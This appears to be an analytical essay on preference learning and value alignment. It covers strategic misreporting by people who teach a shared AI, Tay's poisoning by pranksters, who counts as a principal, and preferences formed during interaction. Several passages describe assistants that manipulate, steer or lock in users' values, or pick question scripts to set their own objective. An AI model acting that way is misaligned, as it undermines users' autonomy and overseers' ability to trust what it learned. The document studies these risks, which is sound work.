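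The manipulator can't always demonstrate exactly the features she needs to, so she looks for the closest possible demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection against manipulation. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tried this on a five-by-six grid with three features. The manipulator liked the first two features and was indifferent to the third. She did best by being honest when the other person valued only the first feature, but not when they valued only the third.

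### Demonstrations that matter to the demonstrator

Someone who teaches a robot to cook by making dinner also has to eat the dinner. Fickinger and colleagues include such consequences by having person i maximise

β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N))]

This β measures how much she cares about the direct results of her demonstration compared with what the robot does afterwards. It is unrelated to the noise in the Boltzmann model.

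They state that if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, every method is straightforward once β is above M. But they define M as the highest reward for a single step, and a course of action has T steps. A demonstration that isn't her best costs her at least β, since whole-number totals differ by at least 1. It can gain her as much as the difference between the best and worst things the robot might do, which can be T·M. The paper gives no proof of its bound, and the threshold that this argument supports is

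β > T · M

With 40 steps and rewards of up to 10, β would have to exceed 400 rather than 10. A small case shows that the lower threshold isn't enough. Let T = 2, M = 1 and β = 1.5. If a misleading demonstration lowers her direct reward by 1, she loses 1.5. If it also changes the robot's behaviour from something worth 0 to her into something worth 2, she comes out 0.5 ahead. The published bound is correct if there is only one step, or if M limits the reward for a whole course of action. Even above the higher threshold, a person with two equally good demonstrations may choose between them tactically, though either would be honest.

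If rewards needn't be whole numbers, a person can lose much less than β by giving a misleading demonstration. If she is nearly indifferent between her best and second-best demonstrations, she loses almost nothing by switching, so β must be very large to make her honest. In the later paper's grid experiment, the manipulator became honest once β was above 100, and total reward rose significantly.

Direct consequences also encourage honest voting below the threshold. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who each vote for one of three options. The robot carries out the option with the most votes and breaks ties at random, and each person's utilities are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. Voting honestly produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting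 for her second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.4 to her, so she should do that if β = 0. With β = 1, she also gets the option she votes for during the demonstration. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and switching is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80, so she stays honest.

If a is her utility for her favourite and b for her second choice, switching pays in this situation when

(1 + β) · b > β · a + 1/3

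Of all the utilities a voter could have, a fraction 1/(3 + 6β) satisfy this. The fraction is 1/3 when β = 0 and 1/9 when β = 1, which match the paper's figures, and it falls to 1/63 when β = 10. (The earlier paper gives the drop from 1/3 to 1/9 as 1/9, but it should be 2/9.) These figures describe what one voter might want, not how often manipulation happens, since that also requires her to expect the other two to split their votes in just this way.

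An honest demonstration reveals only a person's favourite action, which isn't enough to find the compromise worth 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that lets each person choose repeatedly but carries out each action only the first time she picks it. If she prefers good outcomes sooner, she chooses actions in order of preference. An action gets one point from each person who picks it first, half a point from each who picks it second, a third from each who picks it third, and so on. Half the time, the robot stops early and chooses an action at random. Otherwise, it chooses an action with probability proportional to its points. With K actions, the best possible total utility is at most √(K log K) times what this method achieves, up to a constant factor. Choosing in proportion to points is the same as picking a random person and then a random place on her list, with higher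 places more likely, so it is one of the lotteries that Gibbard's theorem allows.

### From demonstrations to ratings

Most chatbots learn from ratings, and a rater who picks the worse of two responses doesn't have to use it, so β is close to zero. This matters little for paid raters who will never use the chatbot, because they have nothing to gain from changing it, but it matters more for people with strong views about how a system should treat everybody.

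Such people can exploit the Borda count. In the earlier voting example, B won with 145 points to A's 110. If 36 of the 55 raters whose favourite is A pretend to prefer C to B, B falls to 109 points and A wins. Each false click expresses a preference that somebody might honestly have, so a developer would have trouble detecting the tactic.

Comparisons do limit exaggeration in one respect, because a rater can't express how much better a response is. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016, had no such limit. Fickinger and colleagues recount that pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day by sending it many extreme messages. They think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people would have faced consequences for offensive messages. That seems likely, but the same consequences would discourage people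 from honestly expressing unpopular views.

A developer could make ratings matter directly to users by continuing each conversation from whichever response the user chooses. One person's rating changes the chatbot very little, so even this small stake might keep her honest. It would protect less well against an organised campaign, whose members may each accept one worse conversation in return for a large change in the system. It would also favour responses that please people immediately, which was part of the problem with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

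### Who counts as a principal

All of these results start from a given list of principals. A person who isn't on it has a weight of zero, and the others can be unanimous even if she objects. Suppose a navigation app can send 100 drivers on a shortcut down a quiet street, which raises each driver's utility by 1 and lowers the utility of each of 20 residents by 8. If only the drivers are principals, all of them want the shortcut, and the Pareto condition requires the app to use it. If the residents count equally, total utility changes by 100 − 160 = −60, and the app should avoid the street.

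In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system is aligned only relative to some principal, and may serve one well and another badly. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who include developers, companies, regulators and users, from "stakeholders", whom the system affects whether or not they use it. The groups overlap, and LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where they don't. But putting users and companies in the same group hides another conflict, since a user may want to finish a task quickly while the company wants her to keep using the system.

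Predictive policing is LaCroix's main example. These systems are meant to reduce crime, but they learn from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police have patrolled. More patrols lead to more arrests, and the system then sends more patrols to the same neighbourhoods. The people who live there are affected most and have the least opportunity to correct the system. In terms of the assistance game, they give no demonstrations or ratings, and the system learns about them from another principal's records.

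LaCroix also argues that we can't avoid choosing by aligning systems with "the values of humanity". The more people we include, the fewer specific values they all share, until only abstractions such as justice are left. This is a strong objection to looking for common ground, but not to a weighted sum, which works even if people have no values in common. However, somebody has to set the weights, and usually the developers have the power to do so.

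LaCroix acknowledges that including more people makes the objective harder to specify. General-purpose systems affect a great many people. LaCroix contrasts them with AlphaFold, an AI system that has the narrow task of predicting protein structures and directly concerns few people. For general systems, LaCroix thinks institutions should choose the principals, through public consultation, representation of the people affected and democratic oversight.

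Some researchers hope that people who disagree about values can agree on a fair procedure for settling their disagreements. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure doesn't fix a badly specified objective or make an opaque system easier to inspect, and that people with more power and expertise will still have more influence over it. Gibbard's theorem also applies, because a procedure for choosing among three or more sets of weights is itself a voting method. Unless the procedure is a dictatorship or one of the lotteries Gibbard described, some participants may do better by misrepresenting what they want.

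## Preferences formed in the interaction itself

The last of the six assumptions is that everyone knows what they want, because θ exists before anybody acts on it or asks about it. People who mislead a shared robot still satisfy this assumption.

Suppose an assistant asks its principal whether she would rather spend her holiday walking in Scotland or visiting museums in Rome. She has never thought about it, and after a moment she says Scotland. There are three accounts of what happened:

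- Discovery: she preferred Scotland all along and has just found out. θ is fixed, and only her own estimate of it changes.
- Revision: she used to prefer Rome, and something changed her mind, perhaps the conversation. There is a θₜ before every question, but it can differ from θₜ₊₁.
- Construction: before the question, there was no fact about which she preferred. She liked hills, disliked crowds and was curious about Roman history, and she worked out an answer from these. If v stands for such considerations and m for the way the assistant asks, her answer is a function f(v, m).

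The standard model can handle discovery with a better model of the human, as Chan and colleagues did for a person still finding out what she likes. Carroll and colleagues' model, in which the assistant can change θ, covers revision. In both, θ has some value at every moment. If the principal constructs her preferences during the interaction, θ may not yet have a value for the assistant to estimate.

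### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them comes from gambling experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Each student chose between two bets in several pairs, where one bet offered a better chance of winning and the other offered more money. He later put a price on each bet separately. Students who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other one.

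Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about these two bets:

| | Win | Lose | Expected value | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points, chance 11/36 | 150 points, chance 25/36 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 400 points, chance 35/36 | 100 points, chance 1/36 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose B over A all three times, so this wasn't a single slip. If he would really trade at his lowest bids, somebody could sell him A for 500 points, swap it for B, and buy B back for 400. He would then have neither A nor B and be 100 points poorer.

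Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people work out their answers. Someone naming a price for a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the amount they could win matters less. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, their follow-up study at a Las Vegas casino, reports reversals among experienced gamblers playing for real money, even for bets that lose money on average.

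Other kinds of question have similar effects. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people were more willing to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the two rates were equivalent. Survey answers also change with the wording and order of the questions.

The student may still have had a preference between A and B that his bids or his choices didn't accurately reflect. The two bets are also worth almost the same on average, so the case is little evidence that a change of wording would alter a clearer preference, such as not wanting to lose 100 points.

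### Whether experience settles preferences

Charles Plott, who had helped bring these reversals to economists' attention, later defended stable preferences in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His "discovered preference hypothesis" is that people may not know their own tastes at first, but discover them through experience. Inconsistent answers would then be errors, made through inexperience, about a θ that does exist.

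*Preference Discovery* formalizes this in a model where a person has stable preferences and learns them by consuming things. It also cites evidence that errors shrink with practice. When people choose repeatedly and see the results, the gap between their buying and selling prices for an item often narrows, and they can converge on its "true induced value".

An induced value, however, is one that the experimenter assigned. People who converge on it have learned how to pursue a goal they were given, like the Minecraft players who worked from a blueprint. Their convergence doesn't show that they already had goals of their own. A narrowing price gap is better evidence of existing goals when nobody has assigned the values.

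Even then, people might become consistent because choosing changes what they like. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak. To test whether people are discovering fixed tastes or forming them by choosing, we could take people who are new to wine, start half on red and half on white, and then let everyone try everything. If their tastes are fixed, the starting point shouldn't affect what they end up preferring. If choosing forms their tastes, the two groups may settle on different preferences, and every person may still be perfectly consistent. An assistant with one principal sees only one of these histories, so it can't make this comparison.

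Discovery can also stop too early. Someone who gives up on tea after one bad cup may never learn that she likes it. *Preference Discovery* reports an online experiment in which people learned their preferences as the model predicted, but with more error. Plott's reply is therefore most convincing for groceries and films, which people choose often and judge quickly. Few people choose a career or a country to live in often enough to learn from the results.

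### What wording and order do to the inference

Suppose an assistant treats the student's three choices and three bids as six independent pieces of evidence. Let d be his utility for bet A minus his utility for bet B. Under the Boltzmann model, each answer favours A with probability σ(βd), so the bids are likely only if d is positive, and the choices only if d is negative. The best fit is d = 0, which gives his six answers a probability of only 1/64. The assistant concludes that he is indifferent between the bets, though none of his answers suggested this.

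Letting β differ between choices and bids doesn't solve the problem, because noise can bring a probability closer to one half but can't move it to the other side. We could instead give each method m its own bias δₘ:

P(favours A | m, θ) = σ(d + δₘ)

Suppose that, over many more trials, he favours A in 88% of bids and 27% of choices. Then d + δ must be about 2 for bids and −1 for choices. These three accounts fit equally well:

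- Choices are unbiased, so d = −1 and he prefers B.
- Bids are unbiased, so d = 2 and he prefers A.
- The two methods are biased by equal amounts in opposite directions, so d = 0.5 and he slightly prefers A.

More data of the same kind won't help, because only the sums d + δ affect his answers. Somebody has to decide which method to trust, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation can't supply normative assumptions of this sort.

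The order of questions gives a more general test. If the answers to questions X and Y are independent given θ, and their probabilities don't depend on the order, then

P(yes to X, then yes to Y) = Σ P(θ) · P(yes to X | θ) · P(yes to Y | θ) = P(yes to Y, then yes to X)

where the sum runs over every θ. For example, suppose a developer asks people whether an assistant may read their messages to save them time, and whether they want some messages kept from it. A random half hear the question about time first, and 50% of them say yes to both. Among those who hear the question about privacy first, only 20% do. No prior can produce both figures, however many values of θ it covers. The developer has to give up the assumption that the answers are independent given θ, or let their probabilities depend on the order.

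If everyone hears the questions in the same order, however, some prior always fits the answers perfectly. We can let each θ stand for one pattern of answers and set its prior probability to that pattern's frequency. An assistant with a fixed script therefore can't tell from the answers whether the script produced the preferences it learned. It also can't run the test on its principal alone, because she can hear a pair of questions for the first time in only one order.

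An assistant that knows which preferences each script produces can choose its own objective by choosing a script, like the child who chose which parent to ask about a career. To make the learning process uninfluenceable, a designer would have to specify in advance which script determines the objective.

### Aligning a system with the norms of its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the right response is to stop treating preferences as the target. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

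1. People construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or beauty.
2. People can't always weigh these values on a common scale, so they sometimes reach no ranking.
3. The preferences they do reach vary with time, context and company, and more information doesn't remove all of the variation.
4. Some of these preferences are ones an assistant shouldn't serve, because they are harmful or because oppressive conditions produced them.
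5. Preferences are therefore evidence of what matters to people, but an AI system shouldn't take satisfying them as its goal.

They propose a three-stage model of how people construct preferences. A person evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, weighs the results against one another where she can, and then decides. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. She can rank the two countries by security and by freedom, but may be unable to combine the rankings. This differs from indifference, because if the two options had exactly equal utility, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

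The experiments on bets and framing support the first premise, at least for close calls. The second premise is a weaker objection to preference learning than it seems, because an assistant could keep a set of utility functions and act only when they all agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations that leave some options unranked. They also accept ordinary reward learning for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade quality against cost.

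Variation in preferences over time and context matters more to the argument. An assistant that serves someone for years has to decide which of her preferences to act on, and it can't settle this by consulting the preferences alone. The fourth premise is hard to deny in some cases, but it depends on a standard for which preferences are acceptable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align each system with the norms of its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, lets her values change without manipulating them, and won't harm others on her behalf. Such an assistant would help the principal compare Scotland with Rome without asking leading questions or trying to work out which she "really" prefers. It still has to learn her preferences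 to help her, but learning how an assistant should use them is a separate task.

In their view, RLHF already does something like this. Raters usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful a response is, rather than say what they would like for themselves. Their answers are then evidence about a standard, whatever developers call them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by a system negotiate its norms. Where no actual agreement exists, they suggest using the norms that people would agree to. They expect agreeing on norms to be much easier than agreeing on one ranking of all possible outcomes. That seems right for a norm such as not lying to users, but it is less clear for norms about when an assistant should try to talk someone out of a plan.

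Judgements about norms also depend on how people are asked for them. A rater might pick one of two responses as more helpful but score the other higher when she rates them separately, just as the student chose one bet but bid more for the other. Moving from preferences to norms helps only if people hold firmer views about good assistance than about what they want.

### Recording reasons and limiting influence

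*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a list of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the list doesn't record whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which represent why a person cares about something and how her values support one another. For instance, an assistant asked for help with health might find out that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

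"Full-Stack Alignment" applies the same criticism to institutions. Its title refers to aligning institutions along with AI systems. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue in the market. An assistant that understood the user perfectly could still work for a company that measured only her clicks.

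Edelman and colleagues also point out that nobody can ask about every possible comparison, so choosing questions already requires a theory of what people value. To learn whether someone values integrity, an assistant has to know to ask about truth and kindness, or about keeping a promise under pressure. This is a good reason to make the theory explicit, but the theory could still be wrong. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

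Kanwal and Tran make the formation of preferences the thing to govern. In their model, the state at time t consists of the world xₜ, the person's preferences θₜ and her beliefs bₜ. The preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to lasting values. The state changes according to

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

where aₜ is the assistant's action and mₜ is the way it presents information, frames options and asks questions. Designers control m, while training determines a. Keeping them separate helps to show whether a change in the person came from the learned policy or from the design of the interaction.

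The assistant maximises its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preference stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she has little wish that things had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them |
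| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences don't grow |
| Empowerment | The less sure the assistant is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open |

A system can easily satisfy some of these constraints in the wrong way. Reflective endorsement depends on the principal's final preferences, so, like the final-reward objective, it would allow a system to convert Bob. The other constraints would have to prevent this.

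The limit on influence has a gap of its own. If π is the assistant's policy and π₀ the baseline, the constraint measures

distance(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

which compares averages. Suppose a person's politics lie at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1 and would stay there under the baseline. A system that pushes her to one extreme or the other, with equal probability, leaves the average at 0, so its measured influence is zero. Unriggable learning processes had the same weakness. Comparing the whole distributions of θₜ would fix it.

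Kanwal and Tran present the model as a sketch and leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline open. They suggest that a tutoring system might be compared with a human tutor, since a good tutor is supposed to change students. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone with an addiction.

### Assistants that remember old values

A mathematical model from Google DeepMind looks at what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent each user's values by a list of 60 numbers, V. The assistant has its own estimate of them, M. A third list, E, gives the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions, and it drifts over time. At each step

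V ← V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + social influence + random exploration
M ← (1 − λ)M + λV

Here w measures how quickly users learn from experience, λ measures how quickly the assistant updates its estimate of them, and α measures how strongly the assistant pulls users towards that estimate. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust a well-matched assistant and so let it influence them. Utility is higher when values are closer to E, and it comes partly from tasks that users delegate to the assistant.

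The simulations covered 1,000 users, typically for 10,000 steps, and varied the pull, the learning rates, the social influence and the size of sudden changes in E. Stronger pull lowered utility and slowed recovery from these changes. Recovery was slowest when pull was strong and updating was slow.

For one user and a steady drift, they derive how far behind the user falls. Measured in steps, the lag is

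(α + λ) / (λw)

With their default of w = 0.05, this gives:

| Pull of the assistant (α) | Lag when λ = 0.1 | Lag when λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 24 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 40 steps |

The user may not notice. The assistant's estimate trails the user's values by 1/λ steps, or 10 steps at the default setting, however strong the pull is. In the model, people use such a closely matched assistant more than 99% of the time at the default drift, even as both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

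If social norms follow what people value, the assistants slow changes in norms too. Suppose norms respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience. By the paper's formula, norms would then change at 1/2 the speed of the underlying conditions when α = 0, and at 1/7 of their speed when α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

The danger comes from aligning the assistant with the principal's old values. If the assistant's estimate were always current, M would equal V and the pull would disappear. The warning applies to assistants with long memories that update slowly, and the table shows how much it helps to update faster.

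"Lock-in" also overstates part of the result. In one simulation, users with α = 0.5 seemed stuck after a sudden change, but the run ended 120 steps later. The equations imply that, with the default learning rates, these users are slowed but not permanently stuck, because their distance from E eventually halves about every 90 steps, compared with about every 32 when α = 0.1.

The main conclusion follows closely from the assumptions. The assistant affects users only by pulling them towards their past, and utility measures how well they keep up with the present, so a stronger pull has to lower utility. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that E could drift in a harmful direction, for example towards weaker human rights, and that holding on to old values might then protect people. They present the model as a way to find questions for richer simulations and studies of real people.

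To remedy this, Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its pull when the user's values are far from E. It would have to know which values suit the times. They say a real system would need some substitute for this measurement, but they don't provide one.

### Experiments with people

Tomašev and colleagues cite three controlled experiments showing that talking or writing with an AI system can change people's views. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was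 addressing.

These studies concern opinions and factual beliefs, which can change while a person's values stay the same. But beliefs affect what people want. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, students' educational preferences rested partly on mistaken theories of learning, and changed when the students found out the theories were wrong.

In the experiment on conspiracy theories, the AI moved people away from such beliefs, which is the reverse of Bob's case. A strict limit on influence would count this against the system. A rule against increasing factual error would allow it, provided someone reliable decides what the errors are.

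The three experiments don't show how using a personal assistant for years would affect people's values. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to use one or not, and measure their values before, during and well after. They should measure values in several ways, because if people's answers changed only on questions that used the assistant's wording, their values might not have changed at all.

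### Who judges how preferences should form

One defence of the standard model is to include the formation of preferences in the state, as Kanwal and Tran do. The assistant can then predict that the student will favour B when choosing and A when bidding. But, as with Bob's state of mind, enlarging the state doesn't determine which answer the assistant should act on.

Another defence is to learn how a person wants her own preferences to change. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and someone may practise an instrument to enjoy music more. These wishes could be more stable than momentary wants, and Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that people's broadest values are relatively persistent. The assumption that θ exists before the question may therefore be closer to the truth for such wishes.

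But wording matters here too. "Would you like to worry less about work?" and "Would you like to care less about your job?" may describe much the same change, yet a person could easily say yes to one and no to the other. We could ask which wording she thinks is fairer, but her answer may depend on how we word that question too. Wherever the assistant stops asking, it treats the answers at that level as given.

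A defender can also idealise the principal's preferences, serving those she would have if she were better informed and had thought for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It works when she wants something only because of a mistake, but not when her values change and neither her earlier nor her later self is better informed. Edelman and colleagues object that terms such as "full information" contain judgements about what a person should consider, and that these judgements come from outside her preferences.

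Suppose ten arguments bear on the principal's decision. If she would reach the same view whatever order she heard them in, that view is a good candidate for θ, and the standard model can use it. Otherwise, the more than 3.6 million possible orders may produce several idealised versions of her, and somebody has to choose among them. Averaging over the versions, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes for a person's past, present and future selves, still requires somebody to choose the weights.

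Whether the judge's standard brings back a fixed utility function depends on how much it ranks. Kanwal and Tran's target is the person's true well-being over a whole course of events, which the assistant has to estimate. This is a fixed, hidden utility function over histories, as in the standard model, except that well-being replaces her present preferences and the assistant must also obey constraints. Norms need not rank every history. A rule against misleading her, for example, forbids some conversations but doesn't rank Scotland against Rome.

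Even so, the assistant must not be able to influence the rule, or it could satisfy the rule by changing what people count as misleading. This moves the standard model's independence assumption from θ to the norms. That assumption may hold for one conversation, but it is doubtful for assistants that talk to most of the population for years.

A modest approach doesn't require a full theory of legitimate change. The assistant can ask about important matters in several ways, act where the answers agree, and leave the rest to the person. Somebody has to list the fair ways of asking, but that is a smaller task than deciding what the person should want. In the student's case, the assistant would let him choose between A and B but make sure that nobody sold him A for 500 points and bought B back for 400.
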